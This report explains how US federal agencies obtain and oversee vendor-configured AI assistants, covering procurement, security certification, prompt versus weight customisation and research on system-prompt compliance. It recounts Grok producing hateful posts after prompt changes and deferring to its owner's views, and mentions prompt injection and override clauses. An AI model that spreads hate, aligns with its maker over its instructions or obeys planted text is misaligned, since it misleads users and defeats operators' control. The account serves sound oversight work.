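# Overseeing Vendor-Configured AI Assistants in US Federal Agencies

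## How a vendor's AI assistant reaches a federal agency

An AI assistant is software that takes a request in ordinary language and returns an answer, a draft, a summary or code. Civilian agencies buy them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and other companies, often under discount deals negotiated for all agencies by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The companies shape an assistant's behaviour partly by training, which is slow and expensive, and partly by written instructions, which the vendor, a reseller or the agency can rewrite in minutes. An assistant that an agency tested in March may therefore behave quite differently in April, under the same name and contract. Much of the oversight of these products is meant to address such changes.

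### One question, from screen to answer

In October 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, released a test version of FWD Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about the federal workforce. Suppose a budget analyst at another agency asks it for the average federal salary in Ohio. *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (Alder, 2026) describes the middle of the question's path, based on an account by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr. The rest of the path below follows the usual design of such applications.

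The assistant is built on a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does this using its weights, which are numbers learned in training. Everyone who uses the model gets the same weights, unless a customer commissions a specially trained version.

OPM can edit the text that goes into the model. OPM's software puts a system prompt before the analyst's question. This is a set of standing instructions in plain language, which the analyst normally never sees. For a tool like FWD Chat, the instructions would describe the database, ask for a query and set the manner of the reply. Starr said that OPM built the tool "to report what the data says, not to offer commentary or policy recommendations", and that the written description with each answer took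 trial and error to get right. Developers typically put rules of that sort in a system prompt.

The software then sends the instructions and the question together through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive the results. OpenAI's own rules apply at its end, some trained into the model's weights and some perhaps added as text. The vendor or OpenAI may also run filters, which are separate programs that check the text going in or coming out and block whatever breaks a rule.

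Language models are unreliable sources for salary figures, so GPT-5.6 only translates the question into SQL, a language for querying databases. The query runs against OPM's personnel records, and the tool returns the figure with a short description, suggested follow-up questions and a data download. A dropdown shows the exact query, so the analyst can check how the tool got its number, but she cannot see the instructions that shaped the description.

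The prompt stack is all the layers of instructions that act on one answer. Here, OpenAI, OPM and the analyst each write part of it. The assistant's configuration is everything that shapes it apart from the weights, including the system prompts, the filters, the choice of database and the permission to query it. OPM updates the tool twice a month. Abigail Haddad, an AI engineer who had taken part in user testing, told Alder that she repeated one of her queries after the release and got a better result. She could not have known from the answer alone whether OPM had changed the prompt, the query code or the model.

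### The routes into an agency

OPM built its own application on a vendor's model. Agencies more often buy a finished assistant, and the route by which the assistant reaches the agency determines who else can add to its prompt stack.

The most direct route is a contract with the company itself. GSA signed one with Perplexity (GSA, 2025), which sells an AI search tool, and agencies can order the product from GSA's online store. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, GSA sends buyers to a reseller. Carahsoft, a large distributor of government technology, handles several of these offers. A reseller may only take the order, or it may also set up the product. In either case, the agency's contract can be with a company that did not build the model and may not know when the developer changes a system prompt.

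Agencies can also get a model through the cloud providers that already rent them computing power and storage. OpenAI's current deal covers sales through cloud marketplaces as well as direct and reseller sales. GSA reminds buyers that they may already have AI tools through existing software or government cloud platforms, so an agency can acquire an assistant without setting out to buy one.

Perplexity is also an example of an integrator, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product. Its platform runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own and can connect to an agency's SharePoint files and Outlook mail. The integrator is a fourth author in the stack. The same Anthropic model can therefore reach a federal employee through a Claude subscription, Perplexity or a government platform, with different instructions in each.

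The government platform is USAi, which GSA opened in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Employees can chat with the models and GSA lets them run one prompt through several models to compare the results, while programmers can reach the models through an API. A GSA official described the agency's role as "curator of sorts" in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. An agency that likes what it has tried can stay on the platform or buy the model through the ordinary federal marketplace. One agreement takes the place of separate contracts and security reviews with each vendor. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, calls this taking over the "boring work", as Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, reported. Palmer is also standardising the platform's telemetry, the automatic records of how people use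 a system and how it responds. (A Maryland company called (US)AI has its own deal with GSA, as Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported. It is a different thing.)

### Prices and terms

OneGov is GSA's programme of government-wide technology deals. Before it covered AI, agencies paid $191 per user per year for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year. Under the deal GSA announced in August 2025, it would pay $1 for all its users (GSA, 2025). Google, xAI and Perplexity followed with offers of less than a dollar per agency.

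Some of the cheap one-year offers have now ended. The table lists the terms on GSA's *Buy SI* page as of November 25, 2026, and the ordering routes for ChatGPT come from GSA's announcement of that deal. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that President Trump ordered agencies on September 29 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and that the legal definitions stay the same for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December.

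| Assistant | Price for agencies | Until | Where to order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off usage | December 2028 | OpenAI, resellers, cloud marketplaces |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Reseller |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Reseller |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Reseller |
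| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | GSA's online store |
| USAi (GSA) | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date given | GSA |

OpenAI moved first to consumption pricing, a new model in which an agency pays for the tokens it uses instead of for each user. The agreement that GSA announced in September 2026 runs for 27 months from October 1 and requires no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, and the agreement incorporates GSA's own AI terms and conditions. Anthropic followed in October. Google has kept its flat price through short extensions. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's offer expired on November 15 and that two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of February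 28.

The research firm Gartner warns that agencies will struggle to predict their bills when they pay by the token, because vendors are not open about how they count and charge for tokens (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A few heavy users can run up most of the cost. The system prompt also adds to the bill, since the model processes it again with each request. GSA sensibly advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption reports regularly, but these reports measure only the volume of use and don't cover the quality of the answers.

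Leaving a vendor is also difficult. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted by FedScoop, argues that an agency that switches after a promotional year must pay for the replacement and also bear "the disruption of unwinding months of institutional dependency". This matters for oversight because threatening to leave is one of the few ways an agency can pressure a vendor that changes its product.

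### How many people use them

Most of the public figures measure access. More than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). GSA says the OneGov AI deals have together extended access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is close to the entire federal workforce, including the military, so the figure appears to count people whose agencies could have the tools rather than people who use them. Neither GSA's buying page nor its OpenAI announcement breaks the total down by vendor.

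These numbers could overstate actual use, and some use happens outside the deals. In a Thomson Reuters survey from the summer of 2026, which FedScoop also cited, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. GSA's price list is also not a complete list of the assistants agencies use. Microsoft's Copilot does not appear in it by name, although many federal offices run on Microsoft software.

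### Who does what, and under which rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, writes the policy memos that agencies must follow. GSA negotiates the deals, runs USAi and writes clauses for its own contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards and guidance on managing risk. NIST also houses a centre, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, that tests advanced models and works with their developers on evaluation methods. By October 2026, FedScoop was calling it CAISSI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, reviews the security of cloud services. Within each agency, a chief AI officer coordinates the use of AI and oversees compliance with OMB's memos. These officers don't always hear about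 new tools first. On the afternoon before USAi opened, a person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the officers had not yet been briefed on it.

The main rules, in order of date:

- OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025), "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", covers how agencies govern the AI they use, with extra duties for high-impact AI.
- OMB memo M-25-22 (April 2025), "Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government", covers how they buy it.
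- Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) sets two requirements for language models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, under the name of Unbiased AI Principles.
- OMB memo M-26-04 (December 2025) turns that order into instructions for agencies, including what to ask of vendors.
- GSA's AI contract clause (autumn 2026) puts terms for AI into GSA contracts. GSA issued it about the start of October as a class deviation, a departure from acquisition regulations that takes effect without full rulemaking. People who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved to have it and still worried about how it would work, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

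### What a security approval covers

The FedRAMP status that vendors like to announce is a partial finding about security, though a reader could easily take it for a government finding that the assistant works well. Under rules issued in the summer of 2026, FedRAMP grants a "certification". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the programme dropped the older word "authorization" because people confused it with an Authorization to Operate, the separate approval that an agency itself gives. The preview text of those rules (FedRAMP, 2026) required every agency to complete its own authorisation before using a cloud service inside a federal information system. GSA's buying page still uses the old vocabulary.

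FedRAMP certifications come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level, while B, C and D roughly correspond to the former low, moderate and high levels. According to FedRAMP, the class indicates how much information a company has supplied about its product, not how secure the product is. In November 2026 Perplexity became the first company to earn a Class C certification through the programme's full new fast-track process, which opened its product to GSA and the Department of Agriculture. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certification and Gemini for Government a pilot Class B one, while Anthropic had products at the start of the process. FedRAMP said that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this.

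To move a chat assistant up FedRAMP's queue, a company must offer single sign-on, control access by role, keep each customer's data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies (or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers), and have its product on GSA's contract schedule. In an older draft policy, FedRAMP states that its approval does not certify the nature or quality of what a service does, and describes the aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A secure, reliable assistant could therefore meet all these requirements and still give veterans the wrong deadline for an appeal.

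Finding that out requires a behavioural evaluation, in which someone questions the assistant and judges its answers. GSA does some of this for USAi. Before adding a model to the platform, GSA runs one evaluation of its safety, such as whether it produces hate speech, and another of how well it answers questions. GSA also red-teams the system, deliberately trying to make it fail. Agency administrators can see the results and decide how much weight to give cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias.

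These results are for a model in the configuration that GSA tested. An agency that orders the same model from a reseller gets it with the vendor's system prompt and filters, and may add its own instructions. GSA's scores are some evidence of how that product will behave. They are probably better evidence of the model's general ability than of what it will refuse or how it will word an answer on a disputed subject, because a system prompt can change those behaviors most easily.

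## Customising by prompt and customising by weights

A few words of instruction can visibly change a model's answers. In GSA's *API Documentation*, the guide for programmers who use USAi, a sample request puts "You speak only pirate" ahead of a user's "Hello!", and Gemini 3.5 Flash greets the user as "matey". The weights stay the same throughout. (GSA printed the identical reply a year earlier under an older Gemini model, so the sample is an illustration and not a test record.)

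Customisation by prompt means changing the standing instructions that an assistant's model reads with each request, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 research papers on such instructions and counts a text as a system-level instruction if it persists across conversations, ranks above other instructions or settles conflicts between them. An analyst's one-off question does none of these things, so it does not customise the assistant.

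The instructions in a prompt have an effect because developers train models to prioritise them over what the user types, so that effect depends on the model's weights. The same instruction may change one model's answers a lot and another's hardly at all, and studies disagree about how reliably any model complies.

### Other ways to change the same behaviour

Suppose a benefits agency wants its assistant to stop advising people on appeals. It could add a line to the system prompt that sends such questions to a caseworker. It also has four other options:

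- Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. The agency could pay for training on several hundred sample conversations in which the assistant refers the person to a caseworker. This changes the weights.
- A content filter could detect questions about appeals and block them before they reach the model. The model would behave as before on everything that got through.
- Document retrieval is software that searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The agency could take its appeals manual out of the collection. The model might still answer from what it learned in training, probably less accurately.
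- Tool permissions determine what the assistant can do in other systems. Without access to case files, it could discuss appeals in general but couldn't look up anyone's claim.

Retrieval is the hardest of these to separate from prompting, because retrieved passages reach the model as text, just as the system prompt does. GSA warns programmers that uploaded files and web pages may contain instructions meant to manipulate the model (prompt injection). An outsider who plants such instructions is in effect writing part of the prompt. For actions that could do harm, GSA advises programmers to enforce limits in code and not to rely on system prompts alone.

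Federal documents make roughly the same distinctions. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which is OMB's memo M-26-04, lists classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters as separate ways for a vendor to modify another company's model. GSA's June 2026 draft clause also named fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts separately, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The clause GSA issued in the autumn asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for factual answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). That wording covers both weights and prompts.

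The OMB memo confusingly lists the developer's system-level prompts under the heading "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although writing a prompt involves no training. An official who took the heading literally could conclude that the prompt is as fixed as the weights.

### Six differences

| | Prompt | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can make the change | Developer, vendor, reseller or agency, each in its own layer | The developer, and customers who can fine-tune |
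| How fast | Minutes | As long as a training run and a release take |
| Cost | Almost nothing to write, then a charge on each request | A training bill at the start |
| Can a layperson read it? | Yes, given access | No |
| Does it leave a trace? | Only if someone keeps every version | Usually a new model name |
| Do earlier tests still apply? | In part | Only as a rough guide |

An agency's administrators can choose models and configure settings themselves on USAi (FedTech, 2025). They can't retrain a model there because the API only generates replies and converts text into numbers for searching. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so an agency with the staff and computing power could fine-tune its own copy elsewhere.

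The cost advantage of prompts shrinks as they get longer. Some of the papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed report that long prompts slow the system down and cost more. USAi reduces this cost by caching, which stores text the model has already processed so it can be reused. The cache lasts five minutes, so a busy application benefits more than one that gets a question an hour.

Being able to read a prompt is useful because even a layperson can see what its writer wanted, but predicting the result is much harder. One paper in the review describes people who write prompts as "essentially operating blind". A contracting officer would learn nothing from reading a model's weights. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, and most agencies would probably lose little by following that advice.

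Prompt changes can be difficult to trace. Someone can overwrite a prompt in seconds, and Neumann and colleagues found that frequent edits make it hard to tell which version was active at a given time. New weights usually get a new name, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 after Sonnet 5, though the name is only the developer's assurance that nothing else has changed.

GSA tells programmers to rerun their tests whenever they update a prompt, switch models or add source documents. A prompt edit mainly casts doubt on the scores for refusals and wording, while a change of weights could affect any score.

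### One model, two assistants on USAi

The team that built USAi's chat tool gave it system prompts and guardrails, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. The API documentation prints sixteen lines from those prompts and calls them "some of" the total.

Many of the lines concern the model's manner, such as being friendly, using analogies and asking for details when a request is unclear. One calls for "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", which is the wording of the truth-seeking principle in Executive Order 14319. Others restrict what the model will do. According to these, it is not an expert in procurement, health or law and should give only general guidance, should quickly redirect requests on polarising topics, and prefers no political view, company or product.

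An agency may be able to reach the same Claude model through both the chat tool and the API. If a contracting officer asks the chat tool whether a purchase needs competitive bids, GSA's instructions should lead it to give general guidance and advise her to check the regulations. Her agency could also build a procurement assistant on the API, with a prompt that asks for a direct answer and the exact clause. Both assistants run on the same weights, but a tester who asked them the same fifty procurement questions could reach opposite conclusions about how helpful Claude is. Similarly, a neutrality test on abortion or immigration in the chat tool may mostly measure GSA's instruction to change the subject.

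An agency that uses the API doesn't get GSA's lines unless it copies them. GSA states that such a team is "fully responsible for security and safety", and recommends that it add its own guardrails and system prompts. As of November 2026, what USAi supplies depends on the vendor:

- For OpenAI and xAI models, GSA has switched on the default content filter of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It looks for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and adds protections against prompt injection and copyright violations. The application gets an error message when the filter finds harmful content.
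- For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, there is nothing beyond the guardrails that the model providers supply.

A year earlier, GSA's *API documentation* listed no OpenAI or xAI models and described no added guardrails for any model. An agency that still relied on that version would be wrong about two vendors. A more practical risk is that an agency could switch its application from GPT to Claude to save money and lose the Azure filter without changing its prompt. The filter does not check whether an answer is true or politically neutral.

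The notice partly conflicts with GSA's sales pitch. In October 2026, Ryan Palmer told agencies that GSA handles the acquisition and testing issues so that their teams "can just rapidly turn the key", as Bracken reported. That fairly describes the chat tool, but a team building on the API still has a lot of work to do. GSA (2026), in the privacy assessment for its own use of USAi, also requires a separate privacy review for any system that sends data to the API. The same document uses "system prompts" to mean on-screen notices that warn employees against entering sensitive information, rather than instructions to the model.

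Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and logs the changes, but these updates don't apply to its API, as Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) noted. An agency that read the published prompts would learn little about a Claude application built by an integrator.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The best-documented cases of prompt changes going wrong are from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They involved the public bot that replies to posts on the social network X, not a government product.

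At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI described the new text only as a direction to "provide a specific response on a political topic". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quoted the words "even if the query is unrelated", which apparently ended the instruction.

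That ending would explain the outputs. A user trying to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described a similar response to a question about another player's statistics. In both accounts, the behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

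xAI repaired Grok before it explained what had happened. It posted the explanation late on May 15, after more than a day of questions from reporters. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without authorisation, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

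Because xAI had begun publishing its prompts, outsiders could see an edit it made in early July. In the new text, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, dated the change to Monday, July 7, while Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, placed it over the July 4 weekend. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek and others pointed to the published edit, though she thought Grok's training and source material had probably contributed too.

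xAI gave a different account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it said, an update to code "upstream" of the bot pulled in a set of old instructions that were no longer meant for use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

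To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing or changing one piece at a time to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) quoted. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to match threads full of hate speech instead of refusing.

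The timing favours xAI's account. The complaints Quiroz-Gutierrez described on the morning of July 8 were about conservative answers, such as one that cited the Heritage Foundation to argue against electing Democrats. xAI first noticed the worse responses that same morning, after the code update. But the published edit was also active and could have made the responses worse. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that, in tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, though not on social topics such as abortion.

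Outsiders couldn't settle the matter from the public record. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to automate the process. Until a company does that, a published prompt shows what the company chose to upload, which may differ from the prompt the model receives.

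Both accounts attribute the posts to instructions. In xAI's account, the code mattered because it changed which text reached the model. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as calling the fault "independent of the underlying language model". The change did happen outside the model, but a model trained differently might have refused to write those posts under the same instructions.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, had a problem that nobody could have found by reading its prompt. It searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, although its published instructions asked for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it should align itself with the company. xAI responded with a prompt edit that included a line saying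 responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", as Willison reported. So a company can use a prompt to correct behaviour that the prompt didn't ask for, and a later edit could undo the correction. This is one reason to test a model both with and without its system prompt, as GSA said in 2025 that it wanted to do with models including Grok.

### Hard cases

A reseller might customise an assistant by adding one line to its prompt, such as "Where relevant, recommend products from our catalogue." The agency can benefit from the line being readable only if it knows the line exists. Under the OMB memo, an agency may ask a vendor that didn't develop the model what it has added, but this is an optional request, not one of the minimum ones. The agency could also test for such a line by putting the same questions to the reseller's assistant and to the same model through USAi's API with no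 system prompt. If only the reseller's version keeps recommending products from the catalogue, the agency has good reason to ask for the configuration.

A prompt is harder to record and test when software assembles it afresh for each user. xAI keeps its public Grok prompts in Jinja, a language for writing templates, which are texts with blanks and conditions that a program fills in when a request arrives. An agency's template might insert the employee's office, the date and the rules for her grade, so two colleagues who ask the same question would get answers under different instructions. This is still customisation by prompt, but the prompt now includes the template, the code that fills it and the data that go in. xAI attributed the July incident to a change in the code, which an agency that kept only the template would have no record of. The agency would need to save the finished text for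 each request, or at least enough to rebuild it, and test the assistant with prompts built for a range of typical users.

The last case is a government edition that differs from the commercial product in both its system prompt and its weights. Agencies often get a product that businesses also use. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that the GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise. Suppose instead that a vendor fine-tunes a model for government and also writes it a new system prompt. On 100 sensitive but legitimate questions, the commercial edition refuses 20 and the government edition refuses 5. The agency can't tell from these figures whether the prompt or the training caused the difference.

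Someone has to swap the prompts to find out whether the gap in refusals comes from the prompt or the weights. If the government weights refuse 18 questions under the commercial prompt, and the commercial weights refuse 6 under the government prompt, then the prompt accounts for most of the gap, and the vendor could reverse it in minutes. If the results are reversed, the change is mostly in the weights and will probably survive a prompt edit. The vendor may be the only one able to run the swapped versions, in which case the agency has to ask for the results before it signs.

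## How reliably a system prompt controls behaviour

Suppose a benefits agency's assistant has this line in its system prompt: "Do not advise on appeals. Refer the person to a caseworker." An official reads it and concludes that the assistant won't advise anyone on appeals. She is assuming that the text shows what the system is meant to do, and that the system does what the text says. Neumann and colleagues found both assumptions behind the American and European policies they examined, and concluded that neither reliably holds.

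### Intent

A line in a system prompt is usually good evidence that somebody wanted the behaviour it describes, but not always. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to old instructions that nobody still meant to use.

The absence of an instruction from a system prompt is much weaker evidence of how an assistant will behave than the presence of one. The official may have read only the agency's layer of the prompt, and some behaviour, such as Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, isn't called for in any layer.

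The wording of a system prompt can also cause problems. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't specify what counts as help or whom to help. Some developers use software to search for the wording that scores best on a test, and one paper in the review found the resulting prompts "remarkably different from anything a human practitioner would be likely to generate".

An agency can fix much of this by obtaining every layer of the prompt, with dates, and asking the people who wrote it what they meant. It is harder to tell whether the assistant follows the prompt, because reading the prompt can't show that.

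### What 287 papers claim

Neumann and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in December 2025 for work published from 2022 to 2025. They started with 923 records, screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. From these they extracted claims about what system-level instructions are for or achieve, and marked each claim as supportive or critical of a goal. They grouped the goals into eight kinds, of which six concern the AI system and two, implementation and auditability, concern the prompt itself.

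Their appendix counts the claims under 53 narrower labels. The totals below add up those counts.

| Goal | Supportive | Critical | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with people's values | 149 | 75 | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than user-defined ones |
| Accessibility to non-specialists | 52 | 17 | Anyone can edit the text, with immediate effect | People find out what an edit does by trial and error |
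| Adaptability to a domain or role | 560 | 54 | Prompts can convey an organisation's policies | Models drop rules in long or conflicting contexts |
| Performance on tasks | 287 | 81 | Adding task details raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 10 to 13 points in one study | Long prompts can make answers worse, and fine-tuning can do better |
| Stability of behaviour | 99 | 172 | Ranking instructions explicitly can make behaviour more consistent | Rewording or reordering instructions can change the result |
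| Security | 105 | 148 | Defensive instructions can block many attacks | Attackers often extract or override the prompt |
| Implementation (writing and upkeep) | 198 | 61 | Repeated testing and revision improves prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from the intended meaning |
| Auditability | 91 | 74 | Standard tests and records can make prompts traceable | Findings often don't carry over to another model |

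Critical claims outnumber supportive ones only for stability and security, the two goals most important to the premise that a model obeys its system prompt. On stability, which covers whether prompts have consistent effects across contexts and over time, 12 claims are supportive and 72 are critical. On security, which covers whether a model behaves as the people writing its instructions expect, 1 is supportive and 10 are critical. A large majority of claims about adaptability are supportive. This is compatible with the other counts, because prompts readily change what a model does but are less dependable at producing one specified behaviour every time.

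Neumann and colleagues warn that policymakers may have a "false sense of control", believing they have dealt with a risk because the prompt includes a sentence about it. They want disclosure of prompts to be paired with tests of behaviour and records of each version. They also criticise OMB memo M-26-04 for lacking instructions on how to test a prompt's effects.

A review like this can show what researchers have claimed and where they disagree, which is enough to refute the view that the field has settled the question. It can't show how often a particular assistant will fail to follow its system prompt. The figures count claims, so a passing remark counts as much as a careful experiment, and one paper can contribute several. Some claims describe only what a prompt's writer hoped it would do. Researchers who build a tool around a prompt are also probably keener to publish when it works. So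 the 560 supportive claims about adaptability, 91% of all claims about that goal, don't mean that prompts succeed 91% of the time. Neumann and colleagues also didn't track how the claims changed over time, which matters because the models have improved a lot since 2022.

### When the user contradicts the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model follows its system prompt is to put a rule there and have the user ask for something that breaks it. *Control Illusion* (2025) did this with six models of the time. The models' average rates of following the rule ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%. GPT-4o followed it in 40.8% of responses, slightly less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

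Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 499 such conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations. In one, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, Grok 4.20 92.7% and Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight Chinese model, 60.4%. The two studies used different conflicts, so the gap between their scores is only a rough measure of progress. But the gap is very large, and GPT 5.4 also beat GPT 5.2 (90.8%) on identical scenarios.

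A score of 98.3% still means about 17 violations in every 1,000 requests that conflict with the system prompt. Most requests to a federal assistant won't conflict with its prompt, so the overall violation rate would be lower, but the rule is needed for the requests that do.

Compliance also varied by type of rule. Models followed restrictions on topic and tone 93.8% of the time, kept the details the prompt told them to keep 68.7% of the time, and obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. An agency could reasonably use a prompt to keep an assistant on the subject of benefits, but it should use code to block the assistant's access to case files.

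Firmer wording improved obedience only up to a point. When McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed a refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. This doesn't prove that models broke the original rule more often, because to pass at that level they also had to give the prescribed refusal. It shows that a longer, stricter prompt can add requirements that a model fails to meet.

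Some models don't favour the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into those that favour the system prompt, those that favour the user, and those for which the choice of channel makes no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow, and by altering that activity they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They tested this on only one model and four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style, but the result suggests that some disobedience may come from how the model weighs its instructions, and that clearer writing might not fix it.

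### When two layers disagree

An agency's rules often share a prompt with rules that someone else wrote. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 tasks with incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for naming a field in a data file. They changed only where each instruction appeared, not its wording, and scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss families.

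The order of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one the replies followed. When both lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. The preference for the first line also held inside the system message, where a line labelled as the operator's policy came before one labelled as a workspace configuration. Replies followed the second line only 11% to 36% of the time.

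Suppose an integrator pastes its own rules above the agency's in a single system prompt. If its model behaves like these models, it will follow the integrator's rules in most conflicts, even if the contract gives the agency's rules priority. The agency would get little warning from the answers. Laddha and colleagues found signs that a model had noticed the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies.

The same study also found that, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first in the system message took precedence less often than the same text placed first in a user message and labelled with its source. This is the opposite of what a system prompt is meant to produce. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model tested. The study didn't cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, so its numbers may not apply to them. An agency can easily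 check its own assistant by swapping the order of two rules and asking the same questions again.

### Over a long conversation

A model can also become less likely to follow a system prompt rule as the conversation continues. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and later had the user ask for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange came in between, but never when there were eight. Yet when asked whether the user's request conflicted with its instructions, the same model almost always answered correctly.

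That test covered one rule in one model. In a larger test that added Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6, Kariyappa and Suh put zero, four or eight exchanges between the rule and the conflicting request. Failures generally became more common as the number of exchanges increased, especially for rules about the form of an answer.

Two other studies tested how well models kept to rules that the user had set at the start of a conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about system prompts. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models. Compliance with a single rule fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When users added further rules, up to three, during the conversation, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single rule, but 40% when users added more.

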